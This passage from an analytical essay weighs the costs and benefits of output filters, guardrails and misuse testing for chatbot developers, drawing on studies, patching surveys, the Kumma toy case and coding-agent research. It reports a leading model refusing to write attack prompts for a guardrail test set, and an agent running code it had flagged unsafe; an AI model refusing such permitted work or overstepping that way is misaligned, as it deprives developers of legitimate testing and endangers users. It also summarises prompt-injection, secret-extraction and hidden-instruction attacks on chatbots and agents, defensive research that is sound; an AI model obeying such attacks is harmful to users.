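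The answer also depends on whose effort is scarce. The compliance budget originally described an individual's limit, such as that of a clerk deciding whether to encrypt a file. Developers have this limit too, and a tired programmer may put off a dull test even when nobody would object to the time it takes. But a step like misuse testing can take several people days or weeks, which one developer usually can't authorize. The team has to fit the work in before a release date that is often set by somebody above them.

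For most skipped steps of this size, it therefore makes more sense to think of the budget as the team's. The firm sets the budget's size by hiring people, moving deadlines or, as Microsoft does, refusing to release a product until the tests are done. A firm has limits too, but it can often buy more effort if it thinks the result is worth the money. If a rich company says it has no time for misuse testing, that mostly reflects its priorities.

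A founder who builds a chatbot alone needs nobody's permission to delay the release, so lack of authority cannot be why she skips a test. Her hours are also the firm's hours, and if she spends them all getting the product to work, the compliance budget applies to her much as it does to the clerk. She may also not know which test to run, or may have little to lose if the chatbot harms someone else.

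## What do output filtering and misuse testing cost, and what do they buy?

A founder who is short of time may be right to skip a safety step that takes weeks, annoys customers and stops few attacks, but skipping one that takes an hour and stops most attacks is hard to justify. Researchers who count missing filters and tests can't tell these cases apart unless they know how burdensome the steps are and how well they work.

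### What a filter costs

Switching on a ready-made filter takes little work. A developer who uses OpenAI's models can add one field to each request, and OpenAI returns scores for harmful content in both the user's message and the model's reply. The scores don't block anything, so the developer still has to write code that acts on them. OpenAI warns that its filter may flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful subject. A developer who blocked every flagged reply would sometimes replace a sensible refusal with an error message.

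Tuning a filter to the product takes longer, but it can greatly reduce the number of harmless questions the filter blocks. In a test described in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), an untuned filter blocked 85 of 238 harmless questions about legal compliance, while a tuned one blocked only one.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber fits a guardrail to each of its customer-facing agents. A language model reads the agent's code and lists the kinds of request the agent should handle. The guardrail then runs in "shadow mode", making decisions without enforcing them, so that staff can find legitimate requests missing from the list. On the team's own test set, a guardrail with only a general description of the agent caught 57% of requests outside the agent's job. With a list of permitted requests it caught 83%, and after one round of corrections it caught 94%. All three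 versions wrongly blocked just under 4% of harmless messages.

Filters also make customers wait. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) measured average delays from 0.04 seconds for a small classifier to almost 9 seconds for a large model that reasoned step by step before each verdict. The delay is more noticeable if the chatbot displays its reply word by word. OpenAI's scores arrive only when the reply is complete, so the shop has to either hold back the whole reply or let the customer read text it might have blocked.

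Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within a tenth of a second. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet that target consistently, partly because of network delay, so Uber runs an open model on its own hardware. A small company would find it very hard to do the same.

Filtering fees are often a minor cost. Suppose the shop checks a million replies a month, each 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. OpenAI's filter is free. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million, so the bill would be about $50. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives a price of $0.15 per 1,000 "text units", or $300 if each reply counts as two units. The European rate in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* is higher, at about €0.26 per 1,000 units.

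Developers who want to write their own rules can rent a model built to apply them, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists at $0.07 per million input tokens. However, the input has to include the rules every time the model checks a reply. At Uber, instructions and rules make up about 93% of the guardrail's input. At that ratio, checking a million replies would cost about $500.

Upkeep is easier to overlook. Pal and colleagues describe running a guardrail at Uber as an ongoing process, in which each new version has to pass tests on three sets of examples, get a person's approval, run in shadow mode and then work on a small share of traffic. If the shop starts selling gift cards and nobody updates the list of permitted requests, the guardrail may block customers who ask about them. Ready-made filters need some upkeep too. Amazon updates the models behind its filters automatically, but AWS's *How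 Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* advises customers to keep testing them. OpenAI warns that developers who set their own score thresholds may have to adjust them when it upgrades its filter.

### How well filters work

Kumar and colleagues tested 22 guardrails and configurations on harmful and harmless prompts. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a guardrail misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The table shows scores for six of the guardrails on two of the ten datasets.

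| Guardrail | Score on harmless prompts that look harmful | Score on harmful prompts | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 seconds |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.3 seconds |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.2 seconds |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.05 seconds |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1 second |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.86 | 0.99 | 8 seconds |

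Azure's filter let through the harmless prompts but also nearly all the harmful ones. Claude did the best of the six on harmful prompts and the worst on harmless ones, and it took about eight seconds. Step-by-step reasoning didn't always help. On the same harmful prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.97 with detailed instructions alone and 0.96 with reasoning added, which took three times as long. The ranking is a poor guide to what a developer should buy today, because the models are now old and all the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail did well.

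Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in safety must make a guardrail slower, less useful or more likely to block harmless text. Their results support only the weaker claim that existing products differ in this way. Anthropic has since improved on several measures at once. Its earlier filter against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version flagged only 0.05%, needed much less computing and held up better against expert attackers. But part of the new filter relies on the model's internal activity, which developers who rent the model over the internet cannot see, so they will get that improvement only if the provider builds it in.

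A guardrail's settings can matter as much as the choice of product. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) compared guardrails for a programming tutor, where students may try to trick the model into giving them complete solutions. The test used 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, all synthetic.

| Guardrail | Attacks that got past | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
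|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own rules | 46.3% | 0% | 0.003 seconds |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 38.5% | 3.6% | 0.07 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, standard setting | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.4% | 0% | About 1.7 seconds |

NeMo's standard setting blocked about one honest question in six, which would make a tutor annoying to use. The permissive setting removed all of those errors and let through only nine more attacks. A developer who tried only the standard setting might have given up on a product that needed one adjustment. NeMo is expensive, though: Maiorano put the cost of the standard setting at $12.50 per 1,000 questions.

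Maiorano also sent the 171 attacks that had passed the homemade rules to a tutor built on GPT-4.1. The model provider's filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so a better filter in front of the tutor would have prevented no additional harm in this test. The attacks were fairly simple, though, and an automatic check judged the replies and might have missed subtle leaks. A developer who assumes the provider already stops most ordinary misuse will sometimes be right, and she can find out by testing the product with and without the extra filter.

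Results on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three openly available guardrail models on 13 public datasets. On average, the models missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless ones. Determined attackers can weaken many guardrails further.

### Known secrets and harmful advice

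Filters can be much more reliable when the developer knows exactly what they must stop. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt. A second model attacked the chatbot ten times per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from each response. The researchers compared nine set-ups, from no protection to every defence combined.

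Four defences relied on the model to protect itself, for example through written security rules or labels marking the customer's text as untrusted. Each of these leaked almost everything within 300 rounds. A filter on incoming messages failed after 39. By contrast, a fixed rule in the application code, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks. (They also describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

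This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers detected leaks by looking for exact matches, the same thing the filter blocked. A leak that got past the filter would usually have gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply could reword a secret or spell it out letter by letter. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends using such tools before opening sensitive systems to the public.

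The other defences also failed less completely than the headline suggests. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. Fragments of the instructions leaked, but none of the secrets did.

A fixed rule works for an access token because the token is a known string of characters, but harmful advice can be phrased in too many ways to list. Suppose the shop sells camping stoves, and its chatbot must never encourage anyone to use one inside a closed tent, where the fumes can kill. A rule that blocks replies containing "stove" and "tent" would also block a warning against doing this, and it would miss a reply that says the burner will keep the customer warm overnight if she zips everything up. Whether a sentence is dangerous may also depend on the question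 it answers. A filter for harmful advice therefore has to judge meaning, so it will block some safe replies and miss some harmful ones.

Fixed rules do suit permissions, such as whether order 123 belongs to the customer asking. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a tool that stops users from reaching data they have no right to see. Fixed rules made 88% to 90% of its decisions, and a language model made the rest. The model also caught a leak in a response that the rules for incoming requests had missed.

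### When is a filter worth it?

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop's chatbot sends a million replies a month, of which 100 are harmful even after the provider's own protections. A filter catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

harmful replies stopped = 100 × 0.90 = 90

good replies blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter lets 99% of harmless replies through, but it still blocks 111 of them for every harmful reply it stops, because harmless replies are so much more common.

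Whether the filter is worth using depends on how bad the harmful replies are. As in Herley's argument about security advice, the benefit has to exceed the cost to everyone else. Suppose each wrongly blocked reply costs the shop and its customer $1 in lost time and goodwill. Before counting its price, the filter is worth using if stopping a harmful reply saves more than $111. The table shows the monthly gain or loss for three kinds of harm, rounded to the nearest $100.

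| Good replies wrongly blocked | Rude reply, $20 of harm | Unjustified refund, $200 | Leaked home address, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (500 replies) | Gain of $1,300 | Gain of $17,500 | Gain of $449,500 |
| 1% (9,999 replies) | Loss of $8,200 | Gain of $8,000 | Gain of $440,000 |
| 10% (99,990 replies) | Loss of $98,200 | Loss of $82,000 | Gain of $350,000 |

The shop should use only a very accurate filter if the worst the chatbot can do is be rude. A much less accurate one is still worthwhile if the chatbot can reveal where a customer lives, though most of the $5,000 may fall on the customer and not on the shop. If the chatbot gave 1,000 harmful replies a month instead of 100, the same filter would block only 11 good replies for each harmful one it stopped.

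The 1% error rate is plausible. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages in production. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. The 90% catch rate is more optimistic, at least for an untuned filter. If the three models that Faulkner and colleagues tested did as well at the shop as on the public datasets, each would have caught between 41 and 54 of the 100 harmful replies.

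A developer can also improve the result by checking flagged replies a second time. Anthropic's new filter uses a first check that takes little compute and sends suspicious conversations to a more accurate second one. At the shop, the first check would flag 90 harmful replies and 9,999 good ones. If the second check stopped 95% of those harmful replies and wrongly blocked 5% of the good ones, the two together would stop about 86 harmful replies and block 500 good ones, or about six good replies for each harmful one instead of 111. The second check is harder to get right, though, because it handles only replies that another filter has already flagged. A person could review them instead, but at 30 seconds a reply that would take 84 hours a month.

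### What misuse testing costs

The main cost of misuse testing is people's time, because the attacks can be cheap to run. At the rates AWS lists for GPT-5.4, 5,000 automated attacks would cost about $110 if each used 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens across the attacking model and the chatbot. One tester working for a week at $60 an hour would cost $2,400, and a developer would still need to fix what she found.

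Better-protected products take longer to test. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its new filter. In 695,000 attempts against the earlier version, they found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these were methods that worked on every forbidden question in the test, and the testers estimated that finding one took an average of 27 hours. A company with only a week for testing would learn little from such a search.

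But an ordinary product may fail much sooner. When Deep and colleagues attacked chatbots with no added defences, those built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 100 attempts. One built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 attempts to reach its worst leak. The first few hours of testing are likely to be the most useful, because they can expose weaknesses that almost anyone could find.

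Testers also need to know how the product's users talk. Maiorano's rules let through 25% of attacks in English and 74% of those in Portuguese. When attacks asked the model to play a different role, the rules let through none in English and all in Portuguese, so a team that tested only in English would have thought the rules stopped this kind of attack.

Automated tools save some of the work of inventing attacks, but they have limits. When Pal and colleagues asked a leading model to write attacks for their test set, it refused, so they built them from fill-in-the-blank templates. Templates are easy to reuse, but they contain only kinds of attack that people have already thought of.

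### What a limited test can show

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A series of failed attacks proves less. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for *p*:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the shop's tester sends 300 emails with hidden instructions and none works, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such emails would succeed. An attacker who sends 1,000 of them might still succeed up to ten times. The 1% limit also applies only to emails like the ones she tried, and a cleverer attacker would look for ones that are more likely to work.

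Deep and colleagues describe a defence that placed security rules at both the start and the end of the system prompt. In a test of 25 rounds, its worst leak scored only 0.05 out of 1. In a longer test, it held out until round 277, when the score reached 0.95. They warn that tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds can seriously overestimate how well a defence works.

Reading a random sample of replies is a poor way to find rare harms. To conclude that fewer than 100 replies in a million are harmful, the shop would have to read about 30,000 without finding a harmful one, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. Testers have to target likely weaknesses instead, so they won't learn how often harm occurs in normal use.

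Random samples are much better for measuring wrongly blocked replies, which are common enough to show up, but a small test still leaves a lot of doubt. Maiorano's rules blocked none of 111 harmless questions, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.67%. At the shop, that rate would mean almost 27,000 wrongly blocked replies a month. The tool in *BACGUARD* blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, which lowers the upper limit to 0.22%, or about 2,200 replies. Collecting another 1,600 harmless messages is tedious, but a chatbot already in use receives them every day.

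### Which steps can a careful team decline?

Some safety steps are hard to justify skipping, however busy the developer is. She should keep passwords and access tokens out of the system prompt, because the model can't reveal a secret it never receives. The code should check that an order belongs to the customer before the chatbot shows or cancels it. Both steps take little time, need no judgement about the meaning of a reply, and block few or no honest customers. If a secret has to stay in the prompt, it makes sense to add an exact-match filter.

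Launching a chatbot that can issue refunds or read private data is also hard to justify without spending at least an afternoon trying to misuse those functions. This testing may reveal that a single email is enough to trigger a refund, though it won't show that the product is safe.

The case for a filter that blocks replies is less clear. If the chatbot handles only low-stakes questions and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of good replies, a careful team might reasonably leave it off. The team could still run a free filter in shadow mode, where it records alarms but blocks nothing. After a month, the developers could use the recorded examples to estimate how many harmful replies the filter would have stopped and how many customers it would have annoyed.

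Most small teams can also skip building their own version of Uber's guardrail, adding eight seconds of reasoning to every reply, and commissioning 1,700 hours of expert testing. These measures make sense for a company with millions of users or a model that could help someone build a weapon, but a shop that sells phone cases has little to gain from them. An online pharmacy whose chatbot answers questions about doses has much more reason to pay for a carefully tuned filter and expert testers, since one wrong reply could kill a customer.

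## How does building on an AI model differ from keeping passwords and installing patches?

Much of the evidence on skipped safety steps comes from passwords and ordinary software, and building on an AI model resembles that work in several ways. The shop judges its developer on whether the chatbot can handle orders, so safety is a secondary task for her, as encrypting files was for the clerk. When a safety test works, nobody can point to the leak it prevented. But she notices right away if a safety step delays the release or slows the chatbot's replies.

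Some differences make developers more likely to skip safety steps, and others make them less likely. Patches, which fix faults in software, are a fairer comparison than office passwords because professionals install them as part of their job.

### What patching involves

For *Keepers of the Machines*, Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019) surveyed 102 system administrators in the United States, who look after their organisations' computers, and interviewed 17. They divide the work of updating software into five stages: learning that an update exists, deciding whether to install it, preparing for it, installing it, and dealing with whatever it breaks. Even the first stage takes some effort. The typical respondent followed five kinds of source, such as security advisories, mailing lists and blogs.

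| What administrators reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Regularly install security updates | 97 of 102 |
| Regularly install other updates | 63 of 102 |
| Have had an update cause problems | 96 of 98 |
| Test updates | 83 of 102 |
| Do not test updates at all | 10 of 102 |
| Let some software update itself | 44 of 102 |

Administrators test because updates often break things. The most common method is to install an update on a few machines, watch for problems, and then install it on the rest. One respondent ran updates on unimportant machines for more than a month first, which left the important ones unprotected for longer. One interviewee had stopped updating the company's main machines because the updates caused more problems than they solved.

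Time, incentive and authority affect how people manage updates, as they do for developers of AI applications. Of the ten respondents who did no testing, two said they lacked time and three thought their updates were low-risk. Another respondent had too little time to manage updates, but the company would not pay for software to automate them. One more expected to be fired for installing updates before convincing management.

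Still, 97 of 102 is a high rate for a secondary task. The rate across the profession is probably lower, since the respondents were volunteers describing their own work, and many came from Reddit or a conference for administrators. But patching also has features that make it easier to require. One respondent's employer required updates within 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on the fault's severity.

### Testing without an end

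An employer can set a deadline like that because a program can check whether a machine has the patch. A ten-day deadline for misuse testing would mean much less. A team could meet it by typing three rude messages into the chatbot, and even a tester who has tried 300 attacks without success has not strictly finished.

Developers can always do a little misuse testing, which probably makes them less likely to skip it altogether but more likely to stop early. A clerk with no effort left for security sends the file unencrypted, which is a clear omission. A developer in the same position tries five attacks instead of fifty and can truthfully say that she tested. Surveys that record whether a team tests will therefore miss much of the effect of limited effort.

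Testing a patch has no natural end either, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. But an administrator who stops testing too soon usually finds out. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 56 of the 102 administrators said they learned of problems from user or client complaints. A developer who misses a way to misuse her chatbot may hear nothing, since the person who finds it has no reason to complain.

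### Costs that come back

A password takes its owner a little effort at every login, whereas a developer does most of her work on an output filter when she sets it up. Afterwards, the filter adds a delay, a small fee and some wrongly blocked replies to the shop's conversations. These problems affect customers and the firm, so they use up little of the developer's compliance budget. But they give the firm a lasting reason to switch the filter off, while nobody has a reason to remove a patch that has caused no trouble.

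Developers also have to repeat their misuse tests when the model changes. Of the 102 administrators, 48 said they uninstall an update that goes wrong, and 35 said they restore an earlier copy of the software or system. Developers, however, can return to the old model only until the provider retires it.

Models can also change quickly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, records complaints about keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. A team that saved its attacks as automatic tests can rerun them with little effort. A team that tested by hand has to repeat almost all of the work, and is more likely to skip the second round than the first because by then the product is working and earning money.

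### Who gets hurt

Skipped patches can hurt outsiders too. Li and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company whose 2017 breach exposed personal data on more than 140 million people. But an attack on an unpatched machine often also disrupts its owner's business, so the owner has some reason of its own to patch it.

A chatbot can harm people without causing any trouble for the company that owns it. If it tells a child how to light a match, it keeps working, and the company may never learn about the conversation. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that AI makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Another said customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay to build it.

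This makes developers more likely to skip safety steps, even in firms with plenty of time. The exception is an application that a company builds for its own staff. If an internal chatbot leaks the company's files, the company suffers, so its incentives are much closer to those of an administrator with an unpatched server.

### Relying on the model's maker

A small deployer has a decent argument for leaving protection against general abuse to the model provider, which has already done that work with far more money and expertise. In Maiorano's test, the provider's protections stopped every attack that had passed the homemade rules.

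Administrators also rely on suppliers, who write the patches, but they can look up whether a machine has a patch. Because a developer cannot look up whether a model's training covers her product, she has to do the testing she was hoping to avoid.

The argument fails when the danger comes from what the application can do. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers carried out in 2025, with permission, on two proprietary agent products. One was an assistant that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. When the researchers asked its developers afterwards what protections they had put in place, the developers said that users who tagged a bug report for the agent had consented to anything it then did. But an attacker could hide instructions in the report where the user would not see them. The developers had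 also assumed that their cloud systems were secure enough because they had hosted ordinary applications before.

The other product was a platform for customers to build their own agents. Its makers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The model did not make up for this, because it ran some code even after identifying it as possibly unsafe.

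The makers of both products were counting on their users. Many of the developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed trusted their suppliers, while Google puts the responsibility on developers. If everyone assumes that somebody else has dealt with a risk, nobody deals with it or feels that they have skipped anything.

Relying on someone else therefore makes omissions more likely, though two products are too few to tell how much more. It also makes omissions harder to classify, because a team that says after an attack that it trusted someone else may have run out of time.

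### Advice without a rule

A developer who ignores a page of recommendations usually breaks no rule, unlike the clerk who violated her employer's policy by sending an unencrypted file, so "compliance" only partly describes what the developer fails to do. She may still have a limited amount of effort for safety, but most of that effort is voluntary, except at companies like Microsoft that make the checks compulsory.

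Providers' contracts mostly prohibit certain results without specifying the precautions developers must take. OpenAI forbids any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes an OpenAI statement that these rules apply to every developer who uses its models through its API. A toy company that skips misuse tests breaks the rule only if its toy exploits, endangers or sexualises a child, and it faces consequences only if somebody notices.

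Without a rule, nobody asks why a step is missing, so teams are more likely to skip it. But a team that has only advice can start with the most valuable step, if it knows which one that is, whereas the clerk's effort went to less valuable rules.

### A supplier that can cut off access

Ordinary software companies can change software on a customer's systems to some extent through automatic updates. A model provider has much more control because every message passes through its computers. It can switch on a filter for all its developers at once, which works even if a developer does nothing. It can also suspend developers, which gives those who care little about other people's safety a selfish reason to be careful.

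Both powers should make dangerous omissions less common. But the threat of suspension works only if the provider finds out about the problem and the developer cannot simply switch to another model. The case of Kumma, an AI teddy bear, illustrates both limits.

### Kumma

Kumma is a $99 toy bear made by FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. It originally used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer children. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it and three other AI toys for a report dated 13 November 2025. Walker writes in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that problems appeared almost as soon as testing began. The bear explained how to light matches and where to find knives, and discussed sexual fetishes at length.

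CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) notes that the testers acknowledged a child would be unlikely to ask about explicit topics the way an adult would. But the bear kept introducing such topics itself. PIRG also found that some toymakers had added guardrails, which varied in quality and could "break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025), so a toy that fails a test may have weak guardrails rather than none.

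OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's report came out, on terms that neither company disclosed, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy took Kumma and its other AI toys off sale for a safety audit. On 25 November it announced that it had strengthened its safeguards after "a full week of rigorous review" and was gradually resuming sales. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Futurism in *Bear Market* that a week seemed short. MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* reports that FoloToy's website now listed a different chatbot, Coze, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

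Soon afterwards, Futurism found newer OpenAI models available in Kumma's web portal. Neither company would say whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, and it was unclear which model the bear used by default.

The repairs seem to have worked. In December 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained matches or fetishes. A year later the group tested seven toys, and Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But FoloToy may have changed the model at the same time as its own safeguards, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

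If a week's work really did fix most of the problem, the effort involved probably hadn't stopped FoloToy from doing it earlier. The company now had a public scandal, no sales and a list of exactly what was wrong. That resembles the password experiments, in which many programmers added a protection once somebody asked for it. However, the only account of that week comes from FoloToy.

The public record does not show what FoloToy knew before PIRG's report. It may have released the bear without testing for misuse, tested only short, innocent conversations, or found the problem and sold the bear anyway. We therefore can't tell whether this was a case of the knowledge-action gap, let alone whether effort was the reason. PIRG found problems quickly, which suggests that a brief test would have revealed some of them.

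There is clearer evidence that the maker of a second toy knew about the danger. Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny for children as young as three, said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review after PIRG's tests. In November 2026, when Alilo had known about the danger for almost a year, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find knives and bleach. PIRG thinks whatever fix Alilo made was insufficient, so the company may have tried and failed rather than skipped a step.

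The threat of suspension by the provider probably does more to make companies repair a toy after a scandal than to make them test it beforehand. OpenAI acted quickly once PIRG had published, but although it said that it monitors developers, there is no public sign that it had noticed the bear before then. FoloToy could also turn to another supplier within two weeks. Getting access is easy too. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, and that PIRG's researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Cross complains that some AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties" to make toys safe.

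Campaigners want something more binding. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that advocates are also urging American states to ban the toys. The request to the retailers would make testing a condition of sale, much as Microsoft makes it a condition of release. A company that skipped the tests to save time would then lose the sales it had hoped to gain.

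### Who checks after release?

A toy that passes its tests can still go wrong later, and experts have not settled who should monitor it. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who is responsible for monitoring an AI system and who has to fix its mistakes. The toymaker knows its customers but cannot see inside the model, and the model's provider may not know that a child is speaking even though it can see the messages. Participants gave children as an example of users whose presence changes the risks.

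There is also no agreement on how often to check. Rao and colleagues list open questions about what should trigger a new evaluation and when a company may stop evaluating. Some participants were unsure what to do with an anomaly they had found. Others said that many organisations do not look for violations of their terms of service, the rules that a suspension like FoloToy's depends on.

The report's participants also mentioned familiar obstacles, such as the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring people who can do it, and competitive pressure to move fast. Some said organisations may avoid monitoring because it is too expensive, which fits a shortage of effort or a lack of incentive equally well. NIST did not measure how common each obstacle is, so we cannot tell from these views which one matters most.

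The knowledge-action gap is hard to identify after release because there are no agreed standards. An administrator who has 30 days to install a patch knows on the 31st day that she is late. When a provider replaces the model in a toy, the toymaker has no deadline for testing the toy again and may not know that anyone expects it to.

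## Do AI coding agents make safe practice cheaper?

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in plain English, writes the code, installs the libraries and runs the result. The shop's developer can ask one for an output filter, or for fifty emails with hidden instructions, and get them in minutes. If developers skip safety steps because the steps take too much human effort, coding agents should lead them to skip fewer.

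Most research on this concerns ordinary software security, such as whether a hacker can break into a website, rather than whether people can misuse a language model. It still gives a good idea of which parts of the work coding agents make easy.

### One paragraph, 400 applications

For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 specifications for web applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph. This paragraph, about 90 words long and the same each time, asked for standard protections such as hashing passwords and letting users change only their own records. Automatic scanners then checked all 400 applications for weaknesses.

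| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Serious warnings about libraries, total | 198 | 344 |
| Libraries per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Libraries per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

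The paragraph cut findings by about a third, and few safety steps take less effort. It added less than three minutes to the typical building time with Claude Code and less than one minute with Codex, and a developer can paste the same text into every project.

However, the agents often treated the requirements as features to build. Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from 20 JavaScript specifications that described applications with no user accounts. Of the applications built with the paragraph, 36 of 38 included a library for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of 38 built without it. The paragraph saved the developer work on writing protections, but each added library is third-party code that she has to check for known faults and keep up to date.

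Warnings about libraries rose roughly in line with the number of libraries, so the agents were not choosing worse libraries on average. All the serious warnings that came only from the additions were about three libraries. One was a version of bcrypt, which the paragraph had recommended by name. Twelve applications met the same requirements with substitutes and had no serious warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three had about five each. Twelve applications is a small sample, and 11 of them came from Claude Code. If the pattern holds, a developer could avoid most of the warnings by naming the substitutes in her paragraph, but she would first have to know about the problem.

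Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings, and many concerned missing settings that a scanner detects easily. The paragraph also seemed to help less with complex applications, cutting findings by 26% to 30%, compared with about 40% for simple ones. Andročec supplied the paragraph, so the experiment measures the effect of a request but doesn't show how often developers make one.

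### When nobody asks for security

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools the same 81 Python tasks and found 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 resulting pieces of code. Depending on the tool, between 73% and 90% of the pieces had at least one vulnerability. These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because the tasks came from a collection designed to elicit particular mistakes. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities came from leaving debug mode on. GPT-4o, one of the seven tools tested, also flagged 436 of the 995 vulnerabilities, and the researchers did not measure how often it was wrong.

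The tools in that comparison date from 2024. Newer agents are much better programmers, but they still leave out many protections unless somebody asks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks that never mentioned security, then attacked the finished programs. Six recent models wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The researchers favoured difficult cases and gave each model one attempt, so this figure also doesn't measure how often agents write secure code in everyday work.

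The agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. The shop's rule about who may cancel order 123 could easily be unstated. An agent can write the check in seconds, but somebody at the shop has to decide the rule and give it to the agent.

So agents, like the programmers in the password experiments, often need an explicit request. A developer can make it once, in a file of standing instructions for the agent. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 of these files and found that 75.9% covered how to test the code, while 14.8% mentioned security. Adding a paragraph to an existing file takes minutes, so the effort involved probably doesn't explain most of the omissions. Some developers probably didn't realise they needed to tell the agent, and others may have put their security checks somewhere else.

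### From writing to reviewing

Developers who don't ask for security in advance can still check the agent's output for problems. The engineers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed described working this way, which the researchers call a shift from preventive to reactive security. One engineer noticed that the assistant's code accepted any user number sent with a request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. But catching such flaws depends on careful reading, and another engineer admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools", and said he would overlook things and not read line by line.

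The study had no comparison group working without an assistant, so it cannot show that assistants caused the shift. The students in Bonn were not using AI when they forgot about password hashing.

If security now depends on review, it depends on how much code people have time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed.

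| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
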